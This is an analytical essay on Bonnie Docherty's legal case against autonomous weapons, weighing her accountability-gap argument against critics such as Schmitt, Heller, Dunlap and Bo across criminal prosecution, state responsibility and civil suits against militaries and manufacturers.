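# Bonnie Docherty's legal case against killer robots and the accountability gap

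## What Docherty argues and why personal responsibility matters to her

Autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call "killer robots", select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. If one kills civilians in an attack that nobody ordered or foresaw, a court may be unable to hold any person responsible. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, and it is one of the main objections to the weapons. Bonnie Docherty has argued since 2012 that existing law does not close the gap and that states should ban the weapons by treaty.

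Docherty is a senior arms advisor at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses. She also lectures at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and directs its Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative, according to Just Security's author page *Bonnie Docherty*. Much of her earlier work concerned cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. She investigated their use on the ground in Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia, and took part in negotiating the 2008 convention that bans them. The Boston broadcaster GBH, in its profile *Bonnie Docherty*, credits those investigations with helping turn international opinion against the weapon. In her later writing, she returns to cluster munitions whenever someone proposes allowing a dangerous weapon for a few safe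 uses.

Docherty's two main texts on autonomous weapons are joint publications of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, and they state the position of both organizations. She researched and wrote *Losing Humanity* (2012), according to its acknowledgments, with contributions from the students Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck. She also wrote and edited *Mind the Gap* (2015), with significant contributions from the students Avery Halfon and Dean Rosenberg.

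### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

The 50-page report came out on 19 November 2012. Docherty first sorts robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command, as the armed drones of the time did. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. Her term "fully autonomous weapon" covers every out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to matter. In 2015 she defined the same class by its lack of "meaningful human control". Control is meaningful when a person has enough understanding, judgment and power to intervene that they decide on the use of force.

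The clause about slight supervision matters because Docherty does not think an override button always puts a person in charge. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator has about half a second to overrule it, according to the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, whom Docherty quotes. People also tend to trust automated systems against the evidence, a habit known as automation bias. Yet Docherty left C-RAM itself outside her category. She called it automatic because it runs a set sequence in a structured setting. She also wrote that further study would have to settle the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy, so the class of weapons she wanted to ban had no clear boundary from the start.

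Docherty then turns to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. She is thinking of wars in which fighters wear no uniform and soldiers can identify them only by their behaviour. A sensor may miss a hidden rifle, but judging intention is harder. She imagines a frightened mother running after her two children near a soldier, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game and hold fire, while a machine might register one person running toward it and two others with weapons.

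The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have done. Docherty gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may arrive, and the military value of killing the leader depends on who he is and when in the war the attack takes place. She doubts that anyone could program a machine in advance for all such situations or reduce the weighing to an algorithm.

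Docherty had to answer a concrete engineering proposal, the "ethical governor" designed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. This software would check every attack in two steps. The first is a yes-or-no check of whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the attack and whether the weapon's orders require it. In the second, the software estimates the military effect and the civilian damage, and allows the weapon to fire only if the attack minimizes the damage relative to the target's military necessity. Arkin thought it was too early to say whether this would work. The design requires something to have already determined whether the person in view is a combatant and how much the target is worth. Those determinations are the difficult part, and they are where the problems of the toy guns and the school bus arise.

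Docherty also points to restraints on killing that the law doesn't impose. A soldier facing a child with a gun may be legally allowed to shoot but may still look for another way. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator with robots would not have to fear that. Leaders may go to war more readily if they don't have to risk soldiers, and civilians would then bear a larger share of the harm.

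Docherty's last objection is the lack of accountability. When a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, she argues, the commander, programmer and manufacturer would usually escape liability, and punishing the robot would be pointless. She concludes that states should prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons before investing too much in them to give them up.

That last step, on accountability, depends less on the earlier ones than its place in the report suggests. Even if these weapons broke the law no more often than soldiers do, the accountability problem would remain for every unlawful killing that still occurred.

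### Schmitt's objection

Human Rights Watch has answered Michael Schmitt, who chaired the International Law Department at the United States Naval War College, more directly than any other critic. Docherty and two colleagues had already published a response to his legal assessment of the Iraq war in 2003. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), which appeared within three months of *Losing Humanity*, Schmitt mainly argues that Docherty confuses a weapon that is unlawful in itself with a lawful weapon used unlawfully.

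A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, no one could use it discriminately in any circumstances. Schmitt's closest comparison is the SCUD, the inaccurate missile that Iraq launched in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Firing SCUDs at cities was plainly illegal because they could not reliably hit the military targets there, but the missile itself was not illegal because Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a weapon with no ability to distinguish can be lawful if its user sends it against tanks in remote desert or launches it from a warship on the high seas far from shipping lanes.

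Schmitt has the stronger argument about existing law. Human Rights Watch's reply in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) does not really deny that lawful uses exist, but calls them narrow hypothetical cases and predicts that armies would not stay within them. *Making the Case* (2016), also from Human Rights Watch, recalls that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies then used the weapons widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That record is a serious reason for states to make new law on autonomous weapons, but it does not show that existing law already forbids them, as *Losing Humanity* at times seems to imply.

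But Schmitt's point is narrower than it first seems. He accepts that an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities, the setting of Docherty's example of the mother and children, would be unlawful in itself if it couldn't tell civilians from combatants. His desert case is lawful only because a person has already judged the area to be empty and confined the weapon to it by range, programming or time, so it still depends on human judgment, exercised earlier.

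Schmitt and Human Rights Watch mainly disagree about whether humans can judge proportionality well enough before a weapon is deployed. Schmitt would have commanders set a conservative limit in advance on the civilian harm acceptable for, say, destroying one tank. The software could raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading toward or away from the front. Human Rights Watch answers that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack, and that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the strike. How much this matters depends on how far conditions can change between the two decisions, which is very little when a weapon searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes but much more when it patrols a city for a day.

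Schmitt also doubts that human soldiers deserve the credit Docherty gives them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Docherty cites the same disaster as a reason for great care with automated defences. Against her argument about compassion, Schmitt points to Rwanda and the Balkans, where emotion drove the killing. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller defends the potential of these weapons against three fellow scholars, and they still disagree about how humans and machines compare, among other things. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) repeats complaints from Schmitt's side that critics misunderstand distinction and define the weapons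 too broadly.

Of his arguments, the most uncomfortable for Docherty concerns the duty to take precautions in attack, which *Losing Humanity* does not examine. An attacker must choose the available means that will harm civilians least, provided it achieves the same military result without undue risk to the attacker's own forces. The law therefore already forbids using an autonomous weapon when a human-operated one that meets those conditions would do less harm, and a ban would remove the autonomous weapon even when it was the safer option. Human Rights Watch replies that users would probably disregard the duty in some circumstances. That is probably true, but soldiers also disregard it with ordinary weapons, and the reply doesn't address what to do about an autonomous weapon that does spare civilians.

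### The premises that have aged

*Losing Humanity* reported expert predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, and in 2015 *Mind the Gap* still stated that they did not exist. By 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, was calling autonomous weapons "already a reality" and saying that they were spreading fast (*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*). The Red Cross uses a broader definition, which includes weapons that Docherty in 2012 would have called merely automatic. Its statement therefore doesn't prove that every weapon she feared is in service, but it does show that the subject is no longer hypothetical. This also weakens Schmitt's argument that a ban was premature because no such weapon had left the drawing board.

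A second premise is that machines "must be programmed in advance", as Human Rights Watch put it in 2014, 2015 and 2016 when contrasting them with human understanding. This describes software in which an engineer writes a rule for each kind of situation, but not systems that learn from data. Engineers choose the examples and the training goal for such a system, and it learns from these a way to handle cases that nobody listed. The objection that no programmer could anticipate an infinite number of scenarios is much weaker against a system that does not need a programmer to do so.

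Docherty also relied on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello for the claim that a system without emotions cannot predict the emotions of others. That claim was doubtful even then, because a system might learn to recognise fear in a running woman from many examples of frightened people without being able to feel fear. Whether a given weapon can do this reliably enough in combat has to be tested, and opinions about artificial intelligence from 2012 cannot settle it for the systems of 2026.

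None of this affects the legal argument about responsibility, which requires that the weapons sometimes kill unlawfully, that the people behind them sometimes neither intend nor foresee it, and that criminal law generally punishes people for what they intended or knew. Learning systems weaken Docherty's claim that machines cannot follow the law, but they may strengthen her claim that nobody will be held responsible when machines break it. The ICRC warns that adding AI makes these weapons much less predictable, particularly if the AI does not always give the same output for the same input. A commander who could not have predicted an attack is harder to convict for it.

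### Why a state's responsibility is not enough for her

Docherty devotes *Mind the Gap* to accountability. She concedes early on that state responsibility, a country's liability for breaches of international law, would be relatively easy to assign to the state that used the weapon and might lead that state to change its conduct. The gap she means is the lack of a responsible person, whether a human being or a company. She quotes the Nuremberg Tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

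Docherty gives four reasons for insisting that a person be held responsible, and they are not equally strong. One is deterrence. People who expect punishment weigh it against what they hope to gain, and she cites the legal scholar Dinah Shelton for evidence that offences fall as consequences become more certain. A judgment against a state puts no comparable pressure on the officer who decides to launch an attack. Fear of punishment cannot prevent an attack that nobody could foresee, but it can influence the earlier choice to deploy a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

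Retribution depends more directly on having an individual to punish. Punishing an offender acknowledges that the victim was wronged and that the victim's life mattered. It also keeps blame from falling on the offender's whole group. Docherty cites the judge Antonio Cassese, who observed that trials of individuals establish that not all Germans were responsible for the Holocaust. State responsibility cannot do this because it identifies only the country. But retribution requires a guilty person, so convicting a commander who had no way of knowing would not achieve it.

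Docherty's third reason is that the Fourth Geneva Convention and its Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as wilfully targeting civilians or launching an attack knowing it would be disproportionate. This is a difficult argument for her to rely on, because if no person had the required intent or knowledge, there may have been no grave breach and so no duty to prosecute.

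Her fourth reason, the victim's right to a remedy, avoids that difficulty because it covers more than crimes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights a state party violates, and the committee that monitors the treaty holds that a failure to investigate can itself be a breach. The UN General Assembly's 2005 guidelines add that states should enforce judgments in victims' private claims. A remedy can also be compensation, which a state can pay. Docherty values compensation because it restores something to the victim, but she denies that it can replace deterrence and retribution.

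In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch quotes defenders of the weapons who say it would be a mistake to give up a real reduction in battlefield harm for the sake of an "a priori principle" that some human must always be accountable. Human Rights Watch replies that accountability itself protects people, because it deters future violations. The disagreement is partly about whether the prospect of prosecution or a more accurate weapon would prevent more deaths, and neither side gives figures.

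## Can anyone be prosecuted for the killing?

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous munition to hunt armoured vehicles in a set area for two hours. The munition is a small aircraft that selects a target and crashes its warhead into it, without anyone reviewing the choice. Its software misclassifies a bus as an armoured vehicle, and the munition destroys the bus, killing 12 civilians. This case is invented, but it is the kind of killing Docherty considers in the criminal law chapter of Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, where she looks for someone to prosecute, beginning with the machine itself.

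A crime consists of a prohibited act and the mental state that the law requires for it, usually intent or knowledge. The munition can carry out the act by striking civilians, but it has no intent and so commits no crime. International courts generally try only "natural persons", meaning human beings. Docherty argues that even if states changed that rule, a machine could not suffer from punishment or learn from it. Hardly anyone on either side of the debate disagrees. Heller (2023), a Copenhagen professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, names Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias as two of the few legal scholars who think that an autonomous weapon can have a guilty mind.

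Docherty calls this a novel gap because until now humans, whom courts can try, have always selected the targets. But no court can try a rifle either, and nobody thinks rifles create an accountability gap. Whether a gap exists depends on whether the law can hold at least one of the people who made or used the weapon responsible.

### The commander and the programmer

A person is directly responsible for a crime if they commit, plan or order it, or help someone else commit it. The commander in the bus case ordered an attack on armoured vehicles, not on a bus. Docherty concludes that he is guilty only if he launched the munition intending to commit a crime, whether a court compares it to a subordinate or to an ordinary weapon. If it is like a subordinate, he did not order this strike, and if it is like an ordinary weapon, he probably did not foresee what it would do.

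That conclusion is right for some courts and doubtful for others. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and its offence of attacking civilians requires "intentionally directing" an attack against them. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), cites a 2008 decision of that court for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. But Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted that word to include recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Heller also accepts that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, which arises from the practice of states.

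The commander might have read tests in which the software mistook one bus in fifty for an armoured vehicle, and still sent the munition over a road where ten buses would pass. If each bus carries the same independent risk, the chance of an attack on at least one is a little under one in five. The International Criminal Court would probably acquit him, because he did not want to hit a bus and hitting one was far from certain. A court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict him. Docherty's chapter on criminal law does not consider this possibility. Convictions for recklessness would narrow the accountability gap she describes, but only for commanders who knew of the danger.

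She also argues that guilt would be hard to prove, because the operator and the programmers all give the munition something like orders, and each can blame the others even if one of them did mean to kill civilians. Heller answers that a deliberate crime would almost certainly leave a trace in the machine's records, and that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew enough to be guilty. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested the weapon knew that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the officer who activated it did not.

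Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This charge is awkward because it normally requires that someone else committed the crime, and here the officer is innocent and the weapon cannot be guilty. A prosecutor might argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, which the Rome Statute allows even if the officer is innocent. The prosecutor would then have to show that a programmer who knew of a flaw and said nothing had the intent the crime requires.

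### Command responsibility

A superior can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Docherty asks whether this rule could apply if the munition counted as the subordinate, and she finds four obstacles. Command responsibility requires a complete crime, and the munition has committed none. The commander may not know enough to have a duty to act. He cannot punish a machine, and he may be unable to stop one whose main advantage is that it acts faster than people. Finally, he may lack effective control, which the tribunals define as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime.

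The charge fails simply because the munition committed no crime, and Heller agrees with her on this. But he notes that the doctrine still applies between human beings. If the officer who launched the munition committed a crime, the general above him is liable on the usual terms, and the prosecutor need not name the culprit. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2006, in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the superior's control. Heller extends the reasoning to arms companies, whose executives could answer for the crime of an unidentified programmer. He finds one narrow gap specific to autonomous weapons, where nobody can identify the guilty person and that person belongs to no chain of command. None of this would support a prosecution over the bus if no human being committed a crime.

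How much a superior must know to be liable depends on the court. *Mind the Gap* applies the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, under which a commander must at least have "reason to know" of the crime, meaning he already has information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. He is not liable for negligently failing to seek such information. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known" of the crime, which Heller reads as negligence. Under the same article, civilian superiors must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

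The difference would matter if an officer had been using munitions to attack buses on purpose and his general had no warning because he had never asked for reports of the strikes. The general would probably be acquitted under the tribunal's test, but he could be convicted under article 28 if a competent general would have asked. Docherty uses the phrase "should have known" in her summary but applies the tribunal's stricter test in her analysis, which makes the obstacle look higher than it would be at the International Criminal Court. Even so, article 28 covers only crimes by subordinates, so it would not help in a case where the machine alone went wrong.

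Docherty's argument also depends partly on her definition, which excludes weapons whose strikes a human can effectively review and veto. Those are the cases in which a commander would most clearly know of an attack and be able to stop it, so the remaining weapons are unsurprisingly hard to control. Docherty then infers from a weapon's autonomy that it could attack unforeseeably, but an autonomous weapon can be largely predictable. A munition that searches a deserted coast for one type of radar selects its own target, yet its user can predict fairly well what it will do.

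Her argument about prevention is weaker still. She admits in a footnote that the commander could prevent a crime by not launching the weapon, but objects that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the advantages of having it. But a commander who could foresee a crime could have prevented it by not launching, and one who could not foresee it lacked knowledge, which she has already counted as a separate obstacle.

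The definition creates only part of the gap, though. Nobody reviewed the strike on the bus, and the limits on area, time and type of target did not prevent it. One could argue that those limits amount to meaningful human control, so the munition was not "fully autonomous" in Docherty's sense. Even then, it would be just as difficult to prosecute anyone for the 12 deaths.

### Four versions of the bus case

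If the commander launched the munition to kill the passengers, he is guilty of attacking civilians, as Docherty accepts. He is guilty even though the munition selected the particular bus, just as an officer who orders a soldier to kill civilians is guilty even if the soldier chooses the victims. The commander's superior is also guilty if he knew or had reason to know of the plan and did nothing.

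Now suppose that the commander meant no harm, but that the same model of munition hit another bus last week. Docherty asks whether an error by one machine gives notice about that machine alone or about every machine with the same programming. She also asks whether a failure to recognise civilians is a warning about other failures, such as misjudging proportionality. Here the first strike clearly gives notice, because both munitions ran the same software and both hit a bus. Heller argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon that he knew had acted unpredictably. If the commander knew about the first bus and sent the unchanged munition over another bus route, a court that accepts recklessness could convict him, though the International Criminal Court probably would not. If nobody told him, he is not directly responsible in either court, because negligence is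 not enough.

In the third version, this is the first error of its kind, and testing gave no sign of it. Nobody is guilty, as Docherty and Heller agree. Docherty calls the time before the first warning an "accountability-free period", in which a weapon could repeat its criminal acts before anyone had a duty to stop it. This worry is more serious for software than for soldiers, because a hundred munitions launched on the same morning may all have the same flaw, while one soldier's misjudgment does not usually spread to the rest of the army.

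Finally, an operator watching by video may see that the target is a bus and order the munition to break off, but the radio link fails. The operator has done what he could. Docherty holds that command responsibility does not cover acts during a period without effective control, and she notes that people often cite the ability to continue without a link as an advantage of these weapons. A prosecutor would therefore have to examine the decision to launch. If the commander expected jamming and knew that buses used the road, he may have been reckless. If he reasonably expected the link to hold, nobody is liable. The munition was outside Docherty's definition while a human could veto its attack, but came within it when the link failed.

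### Whether soldiers leave the same gap

In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Charles Dunlap (2016) objects to the complaint in *Mind the Gap* that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability". He replies that no one can guarantee accountability, and that existing law has enough tools to impose it when appropriate. He is right about guarantees, since guilty people escape conviction under every legal system. But the tools he has in mind work against a commander who meant harm or knew of the risk. They can't be used against anyone after a first, unforeseeable error. If Dunlap thinks punishment would be inappropriate in that case, his underlying disagreement with Docherty is about whether someone must be held responsible for such a death.

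Dunlap also argues, and repeats in *Autonomous weapons and the law* (2018), that a weapon can be lawful even if no individual could be held criminally accountable for what it does. He is referring to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. He may well be right about existing law, but Docherty wants states to make new law.

In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch answers critics who think existing law is adequate. Its short answer refers to "insurmountable" obstacles to holding anyone responsible. Its longer analysis says, more carefully, that humans would escape responsibility "in most cases", but that a commander who deployed the weapon intending a crime would still be liable. The argument supports only this weaker claim. The analysis adds that command responsibility concerns the prevention of a crime, "not an accident or design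 defect". This is a bigger concession than it seems, because many of the killings that worry Docherty are accidents, and criminal law often leaves accidents unpunished whoever causes them.

Heller's main objection is that human soldiers also leave an accountability gap. A bombardier commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries his bombs from a military base into a civilian area. The same is true of a soldier who fires at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby if dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he genuinely believes it is a tank cannot be convicted either, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Such mistakes are common. Heller cites Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Larry Lewis's estimate of 50 percent for Afghanistan. He concludes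 that the gap left by autonomous weapons counts against them only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave.

*Mind the Gap* makes a flawed comparison. Docherty contrasts the machine's error with a soldier's crime, for which the soldier can go to prison even if his commander knew nothing. She should have compared the munition with a soldier who fires at a bus he honestly takes for an armoured vehicle, because he would go free as well.

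It is less clear how to tell whether one gap is larger than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign, 70 by honest mistake and 30 by crimes, while autonomous weapons would kill 60, all through errors that nobody foresaw. The number of deaths with nobody to prosecute falls from 70 to 60, so by Heller's standard the gap shrinks. The share of deaths with somebody to prosecute falls from 30 percent to zero, so by that measure accountability disappears. Heller's standard is the better one in this example, because it is hard to see why anyone should prefer 40 more deaths so that someone can be prosecuted. But the example assumes that the weapons kill fewer people. If commanders use them more carelessly because nobody expects to be punished, the weapons could kill many more than 60.

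Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, accepts that soldiers' mistakes mostly go unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. She says it happens partly because laws focus on intended harm and partly because political will is lacking. She also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how targeting staff and commanders can each blame a civilian death on somebody else's estimate or on poor intelligence. What the military calls a mistake may then be a failure of the whole targeting process. Bo expects prosecutions to depend less on direct intent and more on whether the user could foresee and understand the risk, and she expects more liability for failures of supervision.

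This is a prediction, and Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers were still debating the subject in March 2026, when the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) opened a series of articles on it. Bo also warns that courts will instead convict the nearest human. She cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots were blamed even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

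Her other objection is that nobody can make Heller's comparison properly. Reliable figures for human targeting errors are lacking, and a weapon's accuracy in tests may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new battlefield. Humans also label the data, set the target profiles and act on the machine's suggestions, so it is often impossible to tell whether an error was human or mechanical. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller calls the lack of figures a legitimate concern but points to psychological studies of decision-making and to statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He adds that no training prepares soldiers for every situation either. He would require the state that wants to use the weapon to prove that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in that situation.

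Heller's rejoinder does not address Bo's claim that the law could punish more of soldiers' mistakes. That claim seems right, and it weakens any defence of autonomous weapons that treats soldiers' present impunity as a fixed standard, but it does little to support Docherty's ban. If states made reckless killing a war crime in every court, they could prosecute more users of autonomous weapons, as well as more soldiers, without prohibiting any weapon. The first unforeseeable error would still go unpunished in both cases.

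### When a human approves the strike

The war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows a limit of Docherty's argument. Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) reported that the AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven's maker, Palantir, replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran an Anthropic model. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported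 that month.

If a human effectively reviewed the Minab strike, it falls outside Docherty's definition, and the person who approved it is an ordinary suspect. Yet if that person honestly believed the school was a military target, a court would probably acquit them of attacking civilians. The review may also be superficial. Bo quotes a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets, in which a source described staff as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each person. Docherty could treat such slight supervision as none. But if the review is real and the reviewer is honestly mistaken, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply, and the families would still see nobody convicted.

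## Can the victims' families sue?

The families of the 12 people on the bus can go to court without waiting for a prosecutor. In a civil suit, they would seek damages from the army that launched the munition or the company that built it, without having to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians. Carelessness is often enough, and for some product defects the company is liable even if it was careful. Civil suits might therefore cover mistakes that are rarely crimes. However, Docherty argues in the civil law chapter of Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* that such suits would almost always fail.

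Docherty works mainly with American law, so suppose the munition was American and the bus was abroad. She chose the United States because it has a reputation as the easiest place to sue over an injury, and because it leads in the technology. If victims cannot win there, she reasons, they are unlikely to win elsewhere. But a country with generous injury law may still restrict suits against its army, and one with stricter injury law may allow more of them. She herself cites a British ruling that let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue for negligence, though not over high-level policy or decisions made in the heat of battle. Her argument is stronger for the victims' home courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, upheld Germany's immunity from civil suits in Italy, even over serious violations of international law.

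### Suing the military

Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue a government without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, the American government consents to many injury claims, with exceptions that preserve its immunity. Docherty expects three of these exceptions to stop the bus case, and any one would be enough.

The discretionary function exception covers decisions that carry out government policy. The purchase of this munition would probably count, and so might the choice to use it near roads with civilian traffic. The foreign country exception covers claims that arise abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States. It applies even where there is no fighting, and courts have used it to reject a claim over an engineer who died in a take-off crash at an American air base in what is now Canada. The combatant activities exception covers claims that arise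 from fighting "during time of war".

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read this last exception broadly in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Some families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, had sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system, for design defects. The court rejected both claims. The judges thought a court could hear the case despite its military subject, and they held that courts can award damages for harm to civilians in wartime, including enemy civilians. The claim against the government failed because Congress had not consented to it. The United States had not declared war on Iran, but the court took the exception's phrase "time of war" to include any significant armed conflict that the executive deliberately enters.

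The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careless. The Ninth Circuit wrote that it applies "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and that it would have applied even if the crew had deliberately shot down a civilian aircraft to further a military objective.

The court gave three main reasons for the exception. Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of lawsuits. War has countless innocent victims, and it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for what they did to save their own lives. Only the second reason fits the bus well. A munition cannot fear a lawsuit or act to save its own life, and the people who bought and tested it were not under fire. A court would still have to apply the statute as it stands, but Congress would have a better case for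 allowing suits over autonomous weapons than over the split-second decisions of a frightened crew.

None of these exceptions depends on the weapon being autonomous, and they would also block the families' suit if a pilot had bombed the bus. They show that a suit against the military will not make up for a missing prosecution, but not that autonomous weapons make civil accountability worse.

### What the United States paid for Flight 655

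Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The court's *Settlement Agreement* sets aside $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 for each death. David Briscoe of the Associated Press reported in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that the rates were $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The wider deal included another $70 million for banking and other claims. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records that both governments confirmed the payments.

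The families had won nothing in the American courts, so this money came through state responsibility, which Docherty considers insufficient. It also came without the accountability she thinks state responsibility cannot provide. The agreement notes the "deep regret" of the United States, but it contains no admission of a breach and states that it sets no legal precedent. According to Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), the United States never publicly punished anyone aboard the ship or in the navy.

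The settlement came more than seven years after the attack, and it depended on a government willing to press the claim. The United States had earlier offered the families voluntary payments "for humanitarian reasons", according to the government legal opinion *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, but families cannot demand a voluntary payment. The families of the bus passengers would have nobody to bargain for them if their own government had launched the munition or was too weak to confront the government that did.

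### Suing the manufacturer

A private company has no sovereign immunity, but American courts have extended some of the government's protection to its military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that design. Nobody could sue the government for choosing it, so the Supreme Court reasoned that the company should not be liable for following it. The protection applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

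Docherty expects makers of autonomous weapons to pass this test, because armies would be closely involved in designing such complex equipment. The bus case is less clear. Suppose the army specified how reliably the munition must recognise armoured vehicles but let the company choose the training images. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The air conditioner's maker could add a safety feature and still fulfil the contract, so it would generally have no immunity for leaving the feature out. A company that trained its software on too few pictures of buses looks more like that maker. It would have a much stronger defence if the army had seen the error rate in tests and accepted it.

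Contractors also had broader protection in combat. In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit held that the makers of Aegis owed no duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against. Allowing a suit over the design would have created the duty that the combatant activities exception rules out. Docherty cites another case in which the exception protected the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwait-Saudi Arabia border.

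The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided 6–3 on 22 April 2026. Fluor was a contractor at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked there under Fluor's supervision built a bomb and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the man as the army had instructed. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's rule barring all suits over a contractor's part in combat activities under military command. It held that the exception protects the military's own decisions, and that a contractor can benefit at most when the suit really challenges one of those decisions.

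The army in the bus case decided to attack armoured vehicles, but it did not decide that the software should mistake a bus for one. If the company broke its contract by training or testing the software carelessly, *Hencely* gives the families a much better argument than they would have had when Docherty wrote. They could still lose, because the *Boyle* test remains. Hencely was also an American soldier suing over services on a base, and the majority did not mention *Koohi* or decide whether a weapons maker owes any duty of care to the people its weapon hits.

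Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that such trials could involve demanding sensitive documents and cross-examining commanders. The bus case would raise that problem, because the company would probably blame the officer who sent the munition over a bus route. Even so, Docherty's description of immunity as an "almost insurmountable" hurdle still fits the military but is now too strong for contractors.

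### Proving that the weapon was defective

Even without immunity, the company could win if the families failed to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, as when a faulty steering wheel seizes up. Docherty wrote in 2015 that courts appeared not to have applied this idea to software, because software is not tangible. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 now expressly counts software as a product. The directive could help only families able to sue in Europe, and it would not remove a contractor's immunity in American courts.

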